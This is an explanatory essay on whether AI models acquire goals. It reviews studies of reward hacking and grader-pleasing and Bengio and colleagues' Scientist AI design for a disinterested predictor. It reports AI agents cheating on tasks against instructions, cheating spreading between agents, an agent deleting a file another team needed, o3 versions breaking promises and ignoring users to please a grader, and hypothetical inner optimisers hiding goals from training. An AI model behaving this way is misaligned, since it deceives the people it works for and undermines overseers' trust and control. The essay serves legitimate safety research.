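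These figures don't show that the models at the top want less. An agent that does the job honestly may pursue its target just as persistently as one that cheats. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. A more careful agent would also have freed up space, but with some regard for the other team. The tracker is therefore better evidence of what agents aim at, and which limits they respect, than of how strongly they want it. It does suggest that developers can make a model very skilled without making it cheat often, unless the low scores only reflect cheating that is harder to detect.

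Christiano's claim that a prompt controls what a model wants also partly holds for cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The models cheated 33.0% of the time without a warning and 8.5% of the time with the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and a warning made four models cheat more often. A model that keeps cheating against explicit instructions seems more likely to be acting on a tendency of its own than one that resists an ambiguous shutdown request.

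Even so, the tendency to cheat depends heavily on the surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. If the agents had a fixed desire to pass tests, they would probably have cheated often without an example. They may instead have inferred from their teammates what sort of work was acceptable, much as a language model infers from a letter what sort of shopkeeper is writing.

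All the models in these experiments had training beyond predicting text, so their behaviour can't show what skill at prediction produces by itself. Chin notes that Palisade's researchers suspect the behaviour comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, which mostly rewards a correct final answer and so may teach models to get round obstacles. One could test this by giving a pretrained model and the agent made from it the same scaffold, long task and obstacles. If the two were about equally good at the task but only the agent kept trying to get past a limit it had been instructed to respect, the cause would be the later training and not the skill.

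## Training a predictor that has no stake in the outcome

If goals come mainly from later training and not from skill, developers may be able to avoid them by training differently. They would have to find and block every way that training can favour answers because of their effects.

### Two descriptions of the target

*FAQ* calls a system goal-agnostic if it has no unconditional preferences about the outside world. It illustrates this with two imaginary programs, InertBot, which does nothing, and DevilBot, which looks for outputs that lead to the worst possible outcomes. A machine containing both runs InertBot when its switch points left and DevilBot when it points right. The machine has no preference about the world that holds in both switch positions, so it is goal-agnostic in a weak sense, but it is not safe.

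The essay therefore also requires that a random sample of the system's behaviour have only a negligible chance of being a dangerous optimiser. A language model's prompt works like a switch with an enormous number of positions, very few of which produce DevilBot. This makes an accident unlikely but gives little protection against people who search for those positions.

To explain why learning to predict would produce such a system, the essay describes a model trained on games of ordinary chess and of antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If the wish to lose pieces affected the model's predictions of ordinary games, those predictions would get worse, and training would weaken that effect. The model therefore learns to apply each player's preferences only when predicting that player's games. The more kinds of author a model has to predict, the fewer preferences they all share.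 This argument is weaker for preferences that nearly everyone has, such as wanting to stay alive. For those preferences, the essay relies on training data that also includes computer programs and the logs of physical experiments.

Bengio and colleagues propose a disinterested predictor whose answers depend only on its initial assumptions, its data and the kinds of model it can represent. Its answers may be wrong, but never in order to achieve something. A goal-agnostic language model will play DevilBot if the prompt calls for it, whereas a disinterested predictor only gives probabilities for statements, so it would estimate how likely DevilBot is to take a particular action.

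### What is most likely, and what will prove right

Suppose a village bank opens on nine Mondays in ten. Every Sunday a program predicts whether the bank will open the next day, and the manager reads the prediction and takes the day off if it is "no". A prediction of "no" is therefore always right, while "yes" is right 90% of the time.

A program that picks the most likely answer according to the old records (the a with the highest P(a)) outputs "yes". A program that picks the answer most likely to prove right if the program gives it (the a with the highest P(a | the program says a)) outputs "no", and as a result the village has no bank on Mondays. The second program has the goal of being right, and it closes the bank to achieve that goal.

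The difference is less clear once the manager reads the answers, because the chance that the bank opens then depends on what the program will say. If the program is sure that it will say "yes", that chance is 90%. If it considers its two answers equally likely, the chance is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%, and "no" becomes the more likely outcome. The program could then close the bank just because it was unsure what it would say, without comparing the results of its answers. So developers also need to specify whether the question assumes that nobody reads the answer or that a particular answer appears.

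### Conditions on training

Training on fixed data, as with the archive forecaster, prevents a program from learning through its score that its answers can change the outcome. It leaves open how the program will behave once people read its figures, and the data may be full of people pursuing goals, whom the program learns to imitate. When developers want to train a new version, Bengio and colleagues allow them to include what happened after deployment as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a separate training run. The live forecaster's monthly retraining is close to this. Its figures can drift, but retraining never compares figures by the results they produce.

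Such a comparison can enter when engineers choose between versions. Bengio and colleagues therefore require engineers to choose a checkpoint (a saved state of the network during training) only by tests on the fixed data, not by how its predictions turned out in use. Companies may find this rule hard to keep because customers also choose between versions.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models selection of this kind. It treats the deployed copies of a model, or its successive versions, as a lineage whose copies survive if people reward what they do. All copies face the same situation in a given round, so a lineage whose copies all take the unrewarded action dies out. Suppose people reward one action in 70% of rounds and another in the remaining 30%, and discard every copy that took the unrewarded one. In the long run, a lineage grows fastest if 70% of its copies take the first action.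 No copy has to calculate this or want the lineage to survive. A rule about how engineers train a single network does not prevent this selection in the market.

#### Scoring only the answers nobody read

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a different safeguard in "Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles" (2017). Their counterfactual oracle earns points only for answers that nobody reads. For the village bank, it could work like this:

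1. The program gives its probability that the bank will open.
2. A random device seals the answer with a probability of 1%, and otherwise the manager reads it.
3. If the answer is sealed, the program receives a score on Monday for how well it matched what happened.
4. If the manager reads the answer, the program receives zero, whatever happens.

The program does best by answering 90%, which is how often the bank opens when the manager has no answer to read. It gains nothing by causing the bank to close, because the manager's day off can affect only Mondays when the program earns no points.

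Training the program only on answers nobody reads removes the incentive to make an answer come true, even though the program learns from live outcomes. But its answers then predict what would happen if nobody read them. If a bank has a 30% chance of a run when no forecast is published, and publishing "30%" raises the chance to 40%, the program's answer is still 30%. That is useful to a regulator deciding whether to step in, but misleading to a depositor. The program also learns from only one question in a hundred, and people must do without the answer to that question. A program that optimized its total score across questions could also use the answers people do read to make later sealed questions easier.

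#### Scoring one answer at a time

Short horizons deal with that last problem. Suppose a forecaster is scored by the quadratic rule, and a bank has a 60% chance of a run each week for ten weeks. Honest forecasts earn an average of 0.52 points a week, or 5.2 in total. But suppose publishing a forecast of 38% in the first week would calm depositors from the second week on, cutting the weekly chance of a run to 5%. The false forecast lowers the first week's expected score by about 0.1 points, but honest forecasts in the later weeks then earn about 0.9 points each, for a total of roughly 8.6. A forecaster trained to maximize only the current week's score would do best by reporting 60%.

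If training adjusts the weights after each forecast, using only that forecast's score, the false figure just lowers the score by 0.1. If training rewards the total score, the false figure raises the reward. *FAQ* makes this point about language models. A model could help its later predictions only by biasing an earlier one, which would make the earlier one worse, and nothing in ordinary pretraining would make up for that loss. If reinforcement learning rewarded all the correct predictions in an episode, the model could learn to *want* to predict well. More generally, the essay argues that frequent, detailed feedback would probably leave less room for unintended goals than a single reward at the end.

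A short horizon doesn't help when an answer affects its own outcome, as at the village bank. It also doesn't help if someone later picks the version with the best record, because long-term results then influence which version is kept.

#### No memory between questions

Bengio and colleagues also require the predictor to be stateless, meaning that it answers each question without keeping any record of earlier ones. It can't store a record on Monday that it has begun to calm depositors and use it to continue on Tuesday.

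But a predictor that stores nothing between questions can still be given its earlier answers, for example if a question includes a newspaper that printed last week's forecast. It can also follow a consistent policy, because the same weights produce every answer. If those weights make every figure slightly too low, the effect adds up over a year even though no answer depends on the one before. Lack of memory makes it harder to adapt a plan as events unfold, which Nate Soares thinks long projects require, but it doesn't rule out a fixed bias.

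### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio and colleagues' design, Scientist AI, combines fixed data, statelessness and the ban on selecting by results with a new way of recording text. It is a three-stage plan with proofs about some of its parts, but nobody has yet shown that a complete version works.

#### Recording text as "someone said this"

The first stage turns raw sources into labelled statements. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven theorems count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record of who said what, where and when. The record "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" can be true or false, even though "Hello!" itself is neither. Similarly, a Flat Earth Society web page claiming that the Earth accelerates upwards becomes a true record that the Society made that claim.

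Suppose a bank's chairman announces that the bank is sound. A language model learns to produce such sentences where chairmen would. Scientist AI records that the chairman said it, and treats "the bank is sound" as a separate statement that may or may not be true. If 70% of banks are sound, and chairmen make this announcement at 95% of sound banks and 80% of failing ones, the announcement raises the probability that the bank is sound only to

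0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 73%

Likewise, the system has to explain why someone said "I must not let them switch me off", and is not rewarded for repeating it. This prevents a predictor from picking up human drives through imitation. It may also help against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document, because the system would treat those instructions as just another thing that someone wrote.

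However, the paper specifies what the labelling must achieve but gives no finished method for it. Many records are hard to classify. A patient's file, for example, contains temperatures reported by a nurse, but also mistakes and the occasional invention. When in doubt, the design treats a record as something someone said. This is cautious, but outside science it leaves few direct facts to learn from. The system might then take "the bank is sound" to mean something like "people would call the bank sound", and so end up imitating people. Bengio and colleagues argue that real facts explain many different people's statements more simply than separate habits of speech do. They present this as an assumption to test experimentally, for example by asking about the same claim both as a fact and as something people say, and in several paraphrases.

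The labelling would also require developers to repeat the training that existing language models have already had. Those models learned from unlabelled text, so the predictor does not start from one.

#### Predicting

In the second stage, a network learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given other statements. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by starting with broad assumptions about how the world might work and updating them on all the labelled data. The loss is zero only if every answer matches this posterior. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so the network only approximates it.

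A second component, the Explainer, suggests statements that might help to answer a question, somewhat as a chatbot writes out its reasoning. For a question about the risk of a bank run, it might suggest "the bank lent heavily to one builder". The Predictor estimates how likely this is and how much it would raise the risk, and averages over several explanations. Whenever a record says that someone claimed something, the Explainer must include the truth of the claim among the possible explanations. If someone claimed that the bank was sound, training therefore gives the Predictor practice at estimating whether it was, even if nobody ever measured this.

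#### Publishing as an intervention

The Predictor must also be able to say what its own answers would do. Bengio and colleagues distinguish sharply here between observing a forecast and setting one. Suppose 80% of the banks for which a newspaper printed a high figure suffered runs. Many of them were already in trouble, which is why the figure was high. Printing the same figure about a healthy bank would not give it an 80% chance of a run. So the Predictor learns to answer questions of the form

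P(run | accounts, do(print 60%))

where "do" means that someone sets the figure from outside, whatever the accounts say. Setting it can change the Predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. Training also passes no signal back through the published figure, so the network can't lower its loss by making a convenient figure appear.

In the third stage, ordinary code selects which figure to publish. It looks for a fixed point, and if there are several, it can take the one with the lowest risk of harm. If there are none, it takes the figure that comes closest to being one.

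The code also contains a guardrail that compares the log-odds of a harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), with and without publication of the forecast. Suppose the harm is a panic that spreads to other banks, and the Predictor estimates its probability at 10% if the newspaper prints the forecast and 4% if it prints nothing. The log-odds are −2.20 and −3.18, a difference of 0.98. If the limit is 0.5, the code withholds the forecast.

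The whole system therefore chooses outputs partly for their consequences. For the bank with three correct forecasts, it might print 10% instead of 90% because a panic is harmful. But this preference is in code that anyone with access can read, and the Predictor only supplies the estimates. The guardrail also relies on silence being safe, but depositors who know that the newspaper withholds frightening forecasts may rush to withdraw their money when they see a blank space.

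### What consequence-invariance means

Bengio and colleagues call training consequence-invariant if it never favours a predictor because of what its answers cause. Formally, the training should treat a predictor and its relabelled version in the same way under any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all the initial probabilities unchanged. Swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin is one such relabelling. The paper proves that the ideal posterior has the corresponding symmetry.

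In one example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and a published prediction that it will move right can influence which way it goes. If left and right are mirror images, a consequence-invariant predictor that pulls the marker towards a point on the right must pull equally hard towards the matching point on the left. So it can't bring the marker from every starting position to a chosen point on the right. It could still bring the marker to the centre, which is its own mirror image.

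This symmetry helps less in the bank example. A bank run is much rarer than a quiet week, so no relabelling that preserves probabilities can swap the two. A run could be swapped with another event of equal probability, but the paper says the protection depends on how many such events the system's language can express, and does not analyse this. The simpler requirement that nothing in training may score the consequences of an answer seems to provide more of the protection here.

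### A bound with two unmeasured factors

Removing the incentive to steer doesn't guarantee that training will never produce a harmful predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with publishing nothing. They prove that, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

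Both factors depend on sorting all possible predictors into bands by their loss, so that predictors in the same band are about equally accurate overall. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are set at random, as they are before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If no band has more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training can raise that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

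The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous share before training is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The average over all bands is therefore also at most C_bad times R_shell. The theorem is secure, but it shows only that the danger is small *if* both factors are small. The claim that they are small rests on an argument and has not been proved.

The argument about R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail monitors a chatbot, and harming 100 healthy users requires it to misjudge 100 messages for each of them. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the figure is only an illustration, but it is rather misleading because the same weights are used to evaluate every message. One general tendency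 to underrate slow harm could produce all 10,000 errors, and if one network in a million had it, the chance would be 10⁻⁶. The paper allows for this possibility, noting that dangerous predictors could be far more common if the relevant errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

C_bad depends on whether anything that training *does* favour happens to go with being dangerous. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this mechanism in reinforcement learning, using an equation that George Price devised for evolution:

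change in a trait's average = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z measures the trait in an output, and w is the weight that training gives that output. In a small artificial task, the reward depended only on the hidden quality of an action. A trait that had no effect on the reward still became more common if it tended to accompany high quality, and rarer if it tended to accompany low quality. A trait that no action displayed couldn't spread.

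Something similar could happen in a predictor. Most recorded alarms about banks were probably false, so a network partway through training might score well by consistently underestimating danger. Further training should correct this bias where it causes errors, but the theorem covers every step of training, including those before the correction. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether quantities that guide training, such as the gradients, can predict which of several equally accurate networks are dangerous. If they can, C_bad may be large.

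Nobody can compute either factor directly. Researchers could refute a low estimate of R_shell by finding many dangerous predictors in a narrow band, but failing to find them would prove little. Networks with randomly set parameters also nearly all predict terribly, so a sample of them provides very little evidence about the low-loss bands where a finished predictor would be.

### Objections to the design

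A network might develop an inner optimiser, an internal process that searches for outputs that serve its own goal. This process could predict well during training only to avoid being corrected. *FAQ* replies that such a goal would have to develop gradually. Before the process could hide the goal, the goal would make predictions worse, so training would weaken it. The most likely exception would be a general-purpose search procedure that predicts well and then switches to another target too suddenly for training to respond. *FAQ* strongly doubts that this would happen.

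The reply is more convincing for a small network than for a large one that thinks for a long time. The essay describes a network that contains a whole world, where a hero goes on a years-long quest to find each next word, and accepts that goals would develop much more easily there. Scientist AI's Explainer also adds room for thinking, but it thinks in written statements that people can read and to which the Predictor assigns probabilities. Bengio and colleagues add that an inner optimiser could do serious harm only through coordinated errors, which the bound already covers. This is true, but the worry then applies to the two unmeasured factors.

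A related problem is that the network might answer that a forecast won't start a panic even though its weights contain the information that it will. AI researchers call extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge". Scientist AI makes this easier for knowledge that the network can state, because explanations contribute to the prediction and training penalises those that don't support their conclusion. Bengio and colleagues accept that the problem remains for knowledge that the network can't express in statements.

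The data and the initial assumptions could also be biased. The whole safety argument is relative to the posterior, so if the posterior assigns too low a probability to a danger, even a perfect predictor will do the same, and so will the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues leave deliberate manipulation of the data outside the scope of their paper, and consider it hard to do and very unlikely to happen by accident. But data can easily have gaps that nobody intended. For example, an archive from before any newspaper printed forecasts contains no evidence about the effects of printing them. Bengio and colleagues suggest filling this kind of gap by setting up small, harmless situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome and adding the results to the data.

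The code around the predictor can also supply a goal, as the central bank's program for keeping depositors calm does. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have shown that agents built this way are safe. In one arrangement they mention, the code takes suggestions from an untrusted AI agent and uses the Predictor only to veto dangerous ones. That agent may well have goals that nobody wrote down. Many individually acceptable answers could also add up to a harmful result, and the paper assumes that the guardrail prevents this.

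Gwern Branwen's objection that agents will outcompete systems that only give answers may be the hardest to answer. Bengio and colleagues reply that code can run searches and experiments on the Predictor's behalf. *FAQ* adds that an optimiser with a badly specified target is often useless as well as dangerous, so buyers have their own reasons to avoid it, and they do avoid agents that obviously misbehave. But nobody has yet shown that a disinterested predictor can match models trained by reward. A design could refute the claim that intelligence requires drives even if no company used it, but it would have to be used to make anyone safer.

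### How rewards bring goals back

Developers reward most current models for results, whether these are a rater's approval or a solved problem. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, asked whether such models learn to do the task or to please the grader, the automated process that scores them. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. So the researchers changed what the model *believed* about the grader:

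1. They wrote two sets of documents. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, it is the reverse.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

They used training on documents because a model that reads about the grader's wishes in a prompt may take the prompt for a test. The models were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They broke the promise at these rates:

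| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on matters such as which quotation marks to use. Their behaviour changed much less over the run when the documents set users against developers and left the grader out. In one example, a version from late in the run was asked for an odd number and told that the grader rewarded even ones, and it ignored the user's request. Training the model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

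This test gives much better evidence of a goal than a single output. Like Kenton and colleagues' test with the mouse and the ice, it changes what the model expects its actions to bring about and checks whether the actions change. The model's actions did change, and they changed more after more reward training. This doesn't show that the model has a drive, because it was working on tasks that someone had set. Højmark and colleagues also say that their measure can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect something else, and that a model may seek reward in one kind of task but not in another.

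The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear, perhaps because Olmo's training was too short or too uniform to produce it.

*Physics of RL* offers some theoretical support for that guess. It analyses a toy model and proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. As a rough calculation, suppose training reinforces successful habits 1,000 times, and each time makes the habit 1% more common relative to others. If there is only one kind of task, a habit suited to that task and the habit of working out what the grader wants both grow about 21,000-fold. If the same training is spread evenly over 100 kinds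 of task, each specialised habit is reinforced only ten times and grows by about 10%, while working out what the grader wants helps on every task and still grows 21,000-fold. That habit could start 10,000 times rarer than the specialised habits and end up about twice as common.

Real training is far more complicated than this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively. Training on varied tasks makes a model generally useful. If that variety also favours reward-seeking, developers who reward a model across a wide range of tasks might strengthen both its skills and its interest in reward, even though the skills don't require that interest.

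Variety seems to have the opposite effect in pure prediction. More kinds of author leave fewer preferences that suit them all, whereas more kinds of rewarded task leave one strategy that suits them all. Researchers could check this by applying the method of Højmark and colleagues to a pretrained forecaster. They would train one copy on documents that say its scorer likes high figures and another on documents that say it likes low ones. If the forecaster only predicts, its figures shouldn't move. (The documents mustn't describe how the forecaster behaves, or it might simply imitate the description.)

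| Condition | Route to goals that it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed training data | Learning to change the outcomes that determine the score | Imitation of people with goals; behaviour once people read the answers |
| No choosing of versions by their results in use | Selection for steering that nobody intended | Selection by customers and competitors |
| Points only for answers nobody read | Making an answer come true by publishing it | Figures that are wrong once published; influence on later questions |
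| A separate score for each answer | Giving up accuracy now for easier questions later | Answers that affect their own outcome |
| No memory between questions | Adapting a plan from one answer to the next | A constant bias; records in the outside world |
| Human text recorded as "someone said this" | Taking over drives from human authors | No finished labelling method; facts that come to mean "what people say" |
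| No rewards for approval or completed tasks | Learning to please the grader | Goals in the surrounding code; weaker performance than rewarded rivals |
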